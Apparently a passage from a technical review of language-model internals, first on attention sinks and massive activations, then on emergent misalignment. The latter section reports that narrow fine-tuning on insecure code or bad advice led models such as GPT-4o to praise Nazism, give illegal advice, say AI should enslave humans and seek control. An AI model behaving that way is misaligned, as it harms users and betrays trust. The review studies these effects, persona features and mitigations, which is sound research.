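With 255 other tokens, the start token's attention weight is 0.4% when *α* is 0 and 92% when *α* is 8. Guo and colleagues proved that if the start token's value is held constant across all entries, *α* grows as ½ log *t*, where *t* is training time. It never stops growing, but each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 1.15. They also proved that when *α* is large and fixed, the entries of the value vector become nearly equal. A vector with equal entries adds the same amount to every output logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. With 64 characters and random starting values, this final vector is about an eighth as long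 as the starting one.

The proofs treat the logit and the value separately and use plain gradient descent instead of Adam. They also allow a stable solution in which *α* stays small and no sink forms. They therefore do not show that every network must develop a sink, though the networks the team trained did.

If softmax causes the loop, replacing it with a function that can give every token zero weight should stop the loop. With ReLU in place of softmax, the head learned to copy within 200 steps without forming a sink or shrinking the start token's value.

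In three-layer models, the start token's hidden state also became extremely large, like the massive activations in language models. When Guo and colleagues replaced Adam with plain gradient descent, the sinks remained but the hidden state stayed at a normal size. Adam rescales shrinking gradients into steps of a steady size, which may explain why the hidden state keeps growing.

### Testing the toy model's predictions in Llama 2 and OLMo

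The toy model implies that a head in a language model should also be active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. Guo and colleagues found a clear example in Llama 2-7B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Head 25 in layer 16, counting from zero, attended mostly to the first token on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. Setting the head's output to zero substantially increased the loss on code but hardly changed it on Wikipedia.

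This intervention supports the claim that the head is dormant when it has a sink. But the team chose this head because its pattern was easy to interpret. Two other heads in the same layer were also dormant on some inputs, but one was more active on Wikipedia than on code, and the other showed no difference between the two kinds of text.

The team tested predictions about training in the checkpoints of OLMo-7B, which run to 449,000 steps. They concentrated on layer 24 and a short passage about summer and winter, then repeated the measurements on 128 Wikipedia extracts. The table shows which predictions they considered confirmed:

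| Prediction about the sink token | Mathematical theory | Toy-task experiments | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its attention logit grows logarithmically | confirmed | confirmed | inconclusive |
| Its value vector shrinks steadily | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |
| Its hidden state grows linearly | inconclusive | confirmed | confirmed |
| Other tokens give it nearly identical logits | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed |

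In OLMo, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to more than 90% of the total. The sink tokens' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the attention logit rose at roughly the predicted rate. The last prediction in the table, that different tokens give the sink nearly the same logit, is the most distinctive because researchers had not previously reported this pattern.

These checks show that the expected changes occur together in OLMo, but the team did not retrain it without softmax to see whether the loop causes them. The closest experiment is by Gu and colleagues, who trained a 1-billion-parameter model with sigmoid attention on ordinary text. It developed almost no sinks, as the toy model would predict.

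The toy task does not reproduce one result from OLMo, which was trained without a start token. OLMo's first token almost always becomes a sink, even when the words are in random order. When Guo and colleagues removed the start token from their toy task, the first character did not become a sink, and trigger and delimiter characters appeared to become sinks instead. The toy task explains why a head would need a sink, but not why the sink in language models is so often the first token when that token has no fixed identity.

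## Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

Massive activations help explain why the sink in a language model is so often the first token, which the toy task left open. A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few channels of the hidden state on a few tokens, whereas an outlier feature is large on many tokens. A 2024 paper describing massive activations found them on the same tokens that act as attention sinks, usually the first token and sometimes a full stop or line break. Because the two nearly always occur together in released models, observation alone could not show which depends on which.

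### How a massive activation forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through seven released models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward step of the second layer writes extreme values into a few channels of the first token's hidden state. The values persist through layers 3 to 30 because each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and the amounts added in these channels are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The feed-forward step of the 31st layer cancels the extreme values by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

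These models use a type of feed-forward layer called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of its input. For the affected tokens, its output in channel *k* is roughly:

$$y_k\approx\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

Here *h̃* is the token's normalized vector, *s* is a direction that all the affected channels share, and *λ<sub>k</sub>* is the amplification of channel *k*. Because the token's component along *s* is squared, making it ten times as large makes the output 100 times as large. The shared direction explains why the affected channels always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

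The first token aligns with *s* because it can attend only to itself. Every head gives it a weight of 1, so each attention layer applies the same matrix to it in every text, which moves its vector towards *s*. More than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but the same tokens rarely did elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar result.

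Before each attention layer, Llama models apply RMSNorm, a normalization step that divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. The following example shows its effect on two pairs of vectors, which differ only in the size of the first entry:

| Hidden state | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, −1, 3) | (0.52, 1.03, −0.52, 1.55) |
| (1, −3, 2, 1) | (0.52, −1.55, 1.03, 0.52) |
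| (1000, 2, −1, 3) | (2.000, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) |
| (1000, −3, 2, 1) | (2.000, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002) |

The first two vectors point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.27. The last two have a similarity of 0.99998, so normalization has removed almost all of the difference between them. Because heads compute their keys from the normalized vector, the first token has almost the same key in every text. A head can learn queries that match this key by default, which makes the first token its sink.

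### Retraining with one effect at a time

Standard models build sinks this way, but other ways might be possible. To find out, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. These models are small only in their training data. The paper reports a budget of 100 billion tokens, a twentieth of Llama 2's, but the settings it lists (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) come to only 10 billion. The team counted heads with a sink much as Gu and colleagues had, using 64-token passages, but accepted a sink anywhere in the first half of the passage.

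| Model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Gate that depends on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate with fixed settings | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |

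Sandwich normalization also normalizes each layer's output, so no layer can add an extreme value to the residual stream. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each entry separately. For example, if it takes the hyperbolic tangent of half of each entry, (1000, 2, −1, 3) becomes (1, 0.76, −0.46, 0.91), and the first entry is no longer far larger than the others. Both changes greatly reduced the massive activations, but the sinks remained. With DynamicTanh, the first token was still usually the sink, though the team did not work out how the model produced this sink.

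SwiGLU is not essential either. When the team replaced every feed-forward layer with an attention layer, activations still built up to 637 over several layers, and 73.9% of heads had a sink.

Sun and colleagues argue that a head needs a large enough head dimension (the number of entries in each query and key) to keep the sink's key apart from the others. Reducing the head dimension to 8 nearly eliminated sinks, but it also reduced the model's attention capacity, and perplexity rose. Using 512 of these small heads restored the total capacity, and only 11.0% of heads had a sink.

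A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. When that number depended on the current token, massive activations and attention sinks both nearly vanished, and perplexity did not rise. When the number was the same for every token, most of the sinks remained. This supports the view that sinks substitute for a gate by allowing a head to turn off for only some tokens.

The model in the last row of the table has the largest activations and few sinks, the reverse of the DynamicTanh result. This result is weaker evidence because the team measured sinks on 64-token passages, and this model never had to predict tokens that early in a text. The measurement would have missed sinks that operate only later.

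### Deleting massive activations from trained models

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that massive activations do cause sinks. They removed what the first feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. The token's hidden state then stayed at most twice as large as those of other tokens instead of growing about a hundredfold, and the share of heads with a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

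They also proved that a massive activation compresses the model's representations, meaning that most of the variation among the token vectors lies along one direction. If the first token's squared length is 99 times the sum of all the other tokens' squared lengths, at least 99% of the combined squared length lies along a single direction. The theorem does not cover sinks, so the claim that massive activations cause them depends on the experiments.

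Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reached a similar conclusion from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. Its massive activation appears in the feed-forward step of layer 7, and strong sinks follow in layer 8. When the researchers zeroed some entries of the first token's input to the later attention layers, the sinks weakened. However, they acknowledge that a sink already appears in layer 7, where attention comes before the feed-forward step that produces the massive activation.

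### Sinks as the cause, through the gradients

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, argue for the opposite direction. Normalization removes most of the direct effect of a vector's size on later layers, so they asked what a large hidden state does during training. Gradients travel backward through the same attention weights that carry information forward. The gradient that reaches the value vector of token *s* is:

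$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t$$

In this formula, *a<sub>ts</sub>* is the attention that token *t* gives to token *s*, and *g<sub>t</sub>* is the gradient at the head's output for token *t*. If 1,000 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention and all have the same gradient at their outputs, the first token's value vector receives 500 times that gradient. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

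When a gradient passes backward through RMSNorm, it shrinks roughly in proportion to the size of the input vector. If the first token's hidden state is 1,000 times larger, the gradient passed to earlier layers is therefore about 1,000 times smaller. Chen and colleagues propose that massive activations grow during training because they limit the gradient concentrated at the first token.

To test whether gradients influence the size of massive activations, one experiment multiplied each value vector by *r*/(*r* + *C*), where *r* is the vector's squared length and *C* is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so this mainly weakens the gradients that reach them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The massive activations shrank, but the sinks remained. A control experiment that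 changed only the gradient calculation had much the same effect, so the smaller value vectors cannot explain it. This is good evidence that gradients influence how large the activations become, at least in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

### What sinks might be for

If sinks can exist without massive activations, something else must explain them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require sinks. In one such task, a model must output zero at every position except at a trigger token, where it must output the average of all tokens so far, excluding the start token.

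The proof relies on softmax weights summing to one, which means a head must distribute its full attention even when it should output zero. If it then gave ordinary tokens substantial attention, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, and they could not supply the average when the trigger arrives. The head therefore has to attend to a token with no content. For a single attention layer, the start token's weight must approach 1 at every non-trigger position as the error approaches zero. With several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. An attention layer that uses ReLU instead of softmax can do the task perfectly without a sink.

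The models in the proof have no feed-forward layers or normalization steps, so their sinks do not depend on the mechanism that Sun and colleagues found in Llama. The theorem covers only one kind of task, but researchers have seen heads in language models do something similar. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token.

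Barbero and colleagues think sinks protect against over-mixing. Attention blends tokens' vectors, and repeated blending can make them too similar to be useful. If each of 32 layers moved every vector a tenth of the way towards the average, only 3% of the original differences would remain. If sinks reduced the movement to a hundredth, 72% would remain. In Gemma 7B, a change to one word of the prompt spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the researchers removed the start token.

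The theory predicts more sinks in larger models. Using a strict threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.3, the team found sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. The theory also predicts more sinks with longer training sequences. Models with 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on 128 tokens at a time, but many when trained on longer sequences.

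Sun and colleagues interpret the role of context length differently. In their models, raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens raised the share of heads with a sink only from 42.1% to 46.0%, while leaving early positions out of the loss sharply reduced that share. They conclude that sinks help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. The two sets of results are compatible, since the shortest maximum Sun and colleagues tested was twice the length at which Barbero and colleagues saw almost no sinks, and Sun and colleagues' models were far larger. Neither group directly measured over-mixing in these experiments, so both explanations could be partly right.

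### Why the experiments disagree

| Account | Main evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations cause sinks (Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues; Shi and colleagues) | Suppressing them in trained models removes or weakens sinks | These models had learned to rely on them |
| Sinks cause massive activations (Chen and colleagues) | Weakening gradients during training shrinks activations but leaves sinks | Tested only up to 1 billion parameters |
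| Softmax makes sinks necessary (Ran-Milo) | Proof for a trigger task, which ReLU attention solves without sinks | Covers one kind of task |
| Sinks prevent over-mixing (Barbero and colleagues) | Changes to a prompt spread further without the start token | Removing that token also makes the input unfamiliar |
| Each can occur without the other (Sun and colleagues) | Retraining with different normalization keeps sinks but not massive activations | Reduced training, and sinks measured on short passages |

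The sharpest conflict, between the first and last rows, comes from the different types of intervention. In a trained Llama model, queries match the nearly constant key of the first token. Deleting the massive activation changes that key, and the model cannot adjust. A model trained without massive activations can learn another way to make a sink. Massive activations are therefore part of how standard models produce sinks, but sinks can form without them.

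Massive activations can cause sinks even if, as Chen and colleagues propose, sinks also cause massive activations. Within one pass through a trained model, massive activations can produce sinks in later layers, while during training the sinks' gradients can push the activations to grow. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. This order is relevant only to the effect within a pass. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied training and found that massive activations and sinks both emerge in Pythia around step 1,000. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so it is hard to tell which came first.

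Sinks may also form differently in different models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) found that sinks in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 weaken drastically without the learned constants that its heads add to their queries. The Llama design has no such constants.

### Whether removing sinks harms a model

The same difference between trained and retrained models explains most of the conflicting results on performance. Barbero and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model with a start token always in the first position. Removing the token afterwards eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. When Shi and colleagues zeroed the first token's entire input to the later attention layers in a finished Qwen3-4B, its average score on five tests fell from 64.4 to 37.9. But when they fine-tuned with the input zeroed, the model learned to do mostly without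 that input and scored 62.2. Zeroing only a tenth of the input's entries in the finished model raised the average slightly, to 64.9.

Retrained models can do well without sinks if they have another way to switch heads off, as Sun and colleagues' gated models did. Ran-Milo's theorem suggests that penalizing sinks while keeping ordinary softmax could damage useful heads or move the sink to another token.

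The evidence on removing normalization is less consistent. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing it eliminates both kinds of outlier but harms performance or stability. But the DynamicTanh model kept its sinks and had slightly lower perplexity than the standard model.

### Gates and learned sink terms in released models

Developers have begun to build the off switch into their models. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 designs. The best one applies a gate to the output *Y* of each attention head:

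$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

*X* is the current token's normalized hidden state, *W<sub>θ</sub>* is a learned matrix, *σ* is the sigmoid function, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If the gate is 0.01, the head contributes almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. The following results are for mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens:

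| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the values | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The first column of results gives the average share of attention, whereas Sun and colleagues counted heads. Gating the values removed most of the massive activations but left a substantial sink, which is another sign that sinks do not need massive activations. A gate that could not close below 0.5 left both the massive activations and the sink almost intact. Extra parameters do not explain the improvement in perplexity, because using the same 201 million parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

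Gating also made training more stable. In a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, a learning rate of 0.008 caused the standard version to diverge, while the gated version trained well. The clearest benefit came when the team extended models trained on 32,000-token texts to handle 128,000 tokens. The gated model then scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of long-text abilities, while the standard one scored 31.7. The two had been nearly equal at 32,000 tokens before the extension. The team released the gated models, which it describes as the first without attention sinks.

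OpenAI took a different approach in gpt-oss, a pair of openly released models with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. Each head has one learned number, *b*, that acts as the score of an imaginary extra token:

$$\alpha_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Here *s<sub>j</sub>* is the ordinary attention score of token *j*. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the extra token's share without rescaling the other weights. In the previous section's example, three tokens each scored −4 and softmax gave each a weight of 0.33. With the extra token and a *b* of 0, each gets a weight of 0.017, and the model discards the remaining 95% of the attention.

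This is close to the extra key with a zero value that Gu and colleagues had tested in models of 60 million parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) cites Xiao and colleagues' work on sinks and a 2023 essay by Evan Miller, *Attention Is Off By One*. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the language model MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same kind of term. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found sinks on the first token in gpt-oss, so the term does not fully replace ordinary sinks.

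## Emergent misalignment: from GPT-4o to models of half a billion parameters

Attention sinks form during pretraining, so researchers had to train models from scratch to test their causes. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model broadly harmful, takes less compute to study because researchers can briefly fine-tune an existing pretrained model.

### The discovery in GPT-4o

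Researchers first reported the effect in early 2025, in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose parameter count is not public. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original experiment and several later ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw but did not mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected. In reply to harmless questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

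To measure this, the team had another copy of GPT-4o judge each answer, and counted misaligned answers by the rule that Haseeb and Tahir later adopted, with a lower threshold for coherence. On eight questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. But the team had selected those eight because they drew interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

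In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Because the code was the same, the team suggested that the model was picking up the intent behind the answers. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned.

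Betley and colleagues later showed that the effect does not depend on post-training as an assistant. They fine-tuned one version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had no such training, on insecure code and another on secure code. The model answered every question with code, so they placed the questions inside a small web program. The insecure-code version gave far more misaligned answers than the secure-code version. The exact rates mean little, because an answer such as code that displays "join my cult" is both insecure and misaligned.

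### Smaller models and smaller changes

Small models trained on insecure code may answer ordinary questions with code or nonsense. Turner and colleagues (2025) instead used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations. According to Betley and colleagues, this produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The rate of misalignment rose with model size except in Gemma. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that Turner's 14-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of answers were coherent.

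Turner and colleagues also reduced the change to the weights, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains a small addition to it. In the simplest version, of rank 1, the addition is the product of two vectors:

$$W'=W+s\,b\,a^{T},\qquad W'x=Wx+s\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The scaling factor *s* is fixed in advance, and training adjusts *a* and *b*. The addition can only push the output along the direction *b*, by an amount that depends on how well the input *x* matches *a*. Suppose *s* is 1, *a* is (0.5, −0.5) and *b* is (2, 1). The addition then contributes (2, 1) to the output for the input (4, 2) and nothing for the input (3, 3). For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, a rank-1 addition has 10,240 adjustable numbers, while the full matrix has 26 million. A rank-32 addition uses 32 pairs of vectors like *a* and *b*.

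Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 addition to a single matrix in the model, so researchers looking for the cause have very little to search.

They also reported an abrupt shift during training, which has held up less well. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-1 experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with risky financial advice. At each step, they compared the trained vectors with their values five steps earlier and five steps later, to see whether training had changed direction. They found a sharp turn at around step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and it did not recur when they retrained the model on good advice and then on bad advice again.

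Rao and colleagues nearly mistook an effect of answer length for immunity to bad advice. After a short period of training on good advice, the model seemed immune to further bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and the immunity disappeared once they matched the lengths.

### Extracting and removing a direction

In a small open model, researchers can record the hidden states behind good and bad answers and compare them. Haseeb and Tahir did this for their three fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 50 prompts that each had an aligned and a misaligned answer:

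$$v=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(\bar h_i^{\text{mis}}-\bar h_i^{\text{al}}\right)$$

Each *h̄* is the average hidden state over the tokens of one answer, so *v* points from aligned answers towards misaligned ones. Adding a multiple of *v* to the hidden state, which researchers call steering, should make a model more misaligned. In the copy trained on sports advice, steering raised the number of misaligned answers from 30 to 48 out of 80. Researchers can also remove a direction by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along it, which replaces *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* if *v* has length 1. Soligo and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models, and had suppressed misalignment in one model with a direction taken from another.

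Haseeb and Tahir used these directions to find the three shared attention heads described earlier. They copied the output of each of 368 heads from a fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the hidden state moved along *v*. The full rankings of heads agreed only moderately across the three fine-tuned models, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.60. Because all three began as the same model, the shared heads are evidence that training on different kinds of bad advice works through the same components in that model, but not that another model would use a similar circuit.

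### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, could examine GPT-4o's internals. They first showed that the effect does not depend on code. Training on incorrect advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics, caused more misalignment than training on insecure code. Misalignment also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward contains much less information than a full example answer, so the team suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model.

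The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's hidden states. They compared the features' activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each. Ten had a strong effect. The strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting that direction from misaligned versions made them behave better.

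This suggests why training a model to give bad advice on one subject also changes its behavior on others. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters. Strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to make bad advice more likely, but that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

The change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but some of the same misaligned models had been used to select the feature, which weakens this evidence. Mixtures of good and bad data provide stronger evidence. The feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the usual test detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

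The effect was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to restore the model fine-tuned on insecure code.

Other work supports parts of this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, steered four open models with similar features and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the features to web pages about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken in misaligned models, and that reactivating some of them restores good behaviour. Fine-tuning therefore probably does more than switch on one malicious character.

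### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

A feature found by comparing models before and after fine-tuning could be a product of the fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this by extracting the persona subspace from a Qwen2.5-14B assistant without further fine-tuning. The model processed the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the hidden states had to come from the description.

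Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each field kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. The overlap between fields averaged 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

The main experiment removed the shared directions from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad data:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
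|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed during fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Same number of random directions removed | 27.5% |
| Persona directions added to the untouched model, at the highest usable strength | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same size to the untouched model had no effect. This is good evidence that the structure existed beforehand and that it can produce broad misalignment. The removal result is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give. Removing the directions may have kept it from learning to play any bad character, which would have left no bad behaviour to spread to other topics. Removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment, so the behaviour must have relied partly on something else by then.

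Nadaf also ran the original test with insecure code. After 375 steps, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, which had been the harmless control in GPT-4o. On a more sensitive measurement, the first training step on insecure code raised the probability of misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on educational code, as expected, but a step on ordinary chat data raised it more than either. The 14-billion-parameter model therefore reproduces broad misalignment from bad advice much more convincingly than the original result with code.

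### Two open models out of twelve

Schreiber and Goldstein tested the original result on a much wider range of models. They took GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, and fine-tuned one version of each on insecure code and another on secure code. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had each fine-tuned model complete every sentence three times. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the version trained on secure code.

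GPT-4o again became misaligned. On the original eight questions, 7.5% of its answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed the effect with both random seeds, while three others showed it with one.

The size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with parameter count across the 13 models. That figure depends heavily on a few very large models, as the authors acknowledge, and on an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, so counting only the parameters used for each token could change the correlation considerably.

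Misalignment also appeared after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided a significant effect while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This point can come early in a run. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and misalignment followed soon after.

Stopping early did not always prevent the underlying change. When prompts told the early-stopped Qwen3-235B to be evil or malicious, or to write insecure code, 43 to 48% of its completions were misaligned. The rates were 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the one trained on secure code.

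These results seriously weaken any claim that insecure code makes language models in general broadly misaligned. They do not show that small models are immune to emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 open models became misaligned, including the one with 4 billion parameters.

### Why the studies disagree about size

A newer comparison found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they measured how far its rate *r* rose as a share of the possible increase:

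$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5, and a rise from 0% to 20% counts as 0.2. The average was 0.57 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, 0.31 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 0.22 for each of two Gemma models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed, possibly because its unusual architecture kept LoRA from reaching much of the network. The study included no model above 70 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether something changes at 200 billion.

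The choice of data explains much of the disagreement. Averaged over the eight models, insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, which agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's result. Insecure code did not increase Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment in their study, but the model was the second most susceptible when Domingues and colleagues averaged over 13 datasets.

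The other differences are large too:

| | Haseeb and Tahir | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | one, 3 billion parameters | 12, from 4 to 671 billion | 8, from 4 to 70 billion |
| Bad data | medical, financial and sports advice | insecure code; medical advice | 13 datasets |
| Length of training | 337 to 397 steps of 16 examples | 43 steps of 128 examples | one pass through the data |
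| Main comparison | original model | same model trained on secure code | original model, with matched good data as a check |
| Measure | share of answers below a cut-off | average score | rise in eight behaviours |

**Metrics.** An average score can miss a rare but extreme behaviour. If 3% of a model's completions dropped from 9 points to 1, its average would fall by only 0.24. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had differences of 0.22 and 0.18 in the two runs with insecure code, and neither was significant. A misalignment rate like the one Nadaf measured after insecure code could therefore go undetected. However, Schreiber and Goldstein got the same classification when they counted very low scores instead, so using an average is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The eight-question test can also miss effects. In Domingues and colleagues' results, insecure code produced a score of zero on it but increased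 discrimination by 0.18.

Comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can exaggerate emergent misalignment, because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken good behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers from a public question site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, which also caused some.

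**Training length.** The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on a similar number of examples to those of Schreiber and Goldstein, but received about eight or nine times as many updates. Zhang and colleagues found, mostly in 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, that misalignment usually increased as the training loss fell. Some of the small models that showed no effect from insecure code might therefore have shown one with more training. Schreiber and Goldstein measured how well each run had learned the task relative to its own final checkpoint, so their percentages can't be used to compare how well small and large models learned it.

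### Whether it is one effect

In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature became more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice, which suggests that the two work at least partly through the same features. But Wang and colleagues found that insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern of behaviour. Models trained on it more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. Bad medical advice is also much closer than code to questions about harm and safety, so a model has to generalize less from it for its answers to those questions to change.

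Experiments on small models have clearly reproduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on bad advice. They have not reliably reproduced the more surprising result that fine-tuning on insecure code causes broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on the same code in an educational setting does not. The persona explanation is well supported for bad advice in a 14-billion-parameter model, but it is still a conjecture for insecure code in the largest open models.

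An experiment on a single model family, with sizes from a few billion to more than 200 billion parameters, could settle most of this. Researchers would fine-tune every size separately on insecure code, the educational version, bad medical advice and good medical advice. They would use several seeds, train until all the models performed equally well on new examples of their tasks, and score the same answers with all three measures. If insecure code and the educational version still produced different results only in the largest models, the dependence on size would be real. If small models showed the difference too, earlier failures to find it there probably came from training length or metrics.

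The same models could test the mechanism. Researchers would extract the persona directions from the largest model before any fine-tuning, then remove them while training it on insecure code. If the model still learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned, and removing random directions instead did not prevent the misalignment, the explanation from the 14-billion-parameter model would also hold for the original effect.

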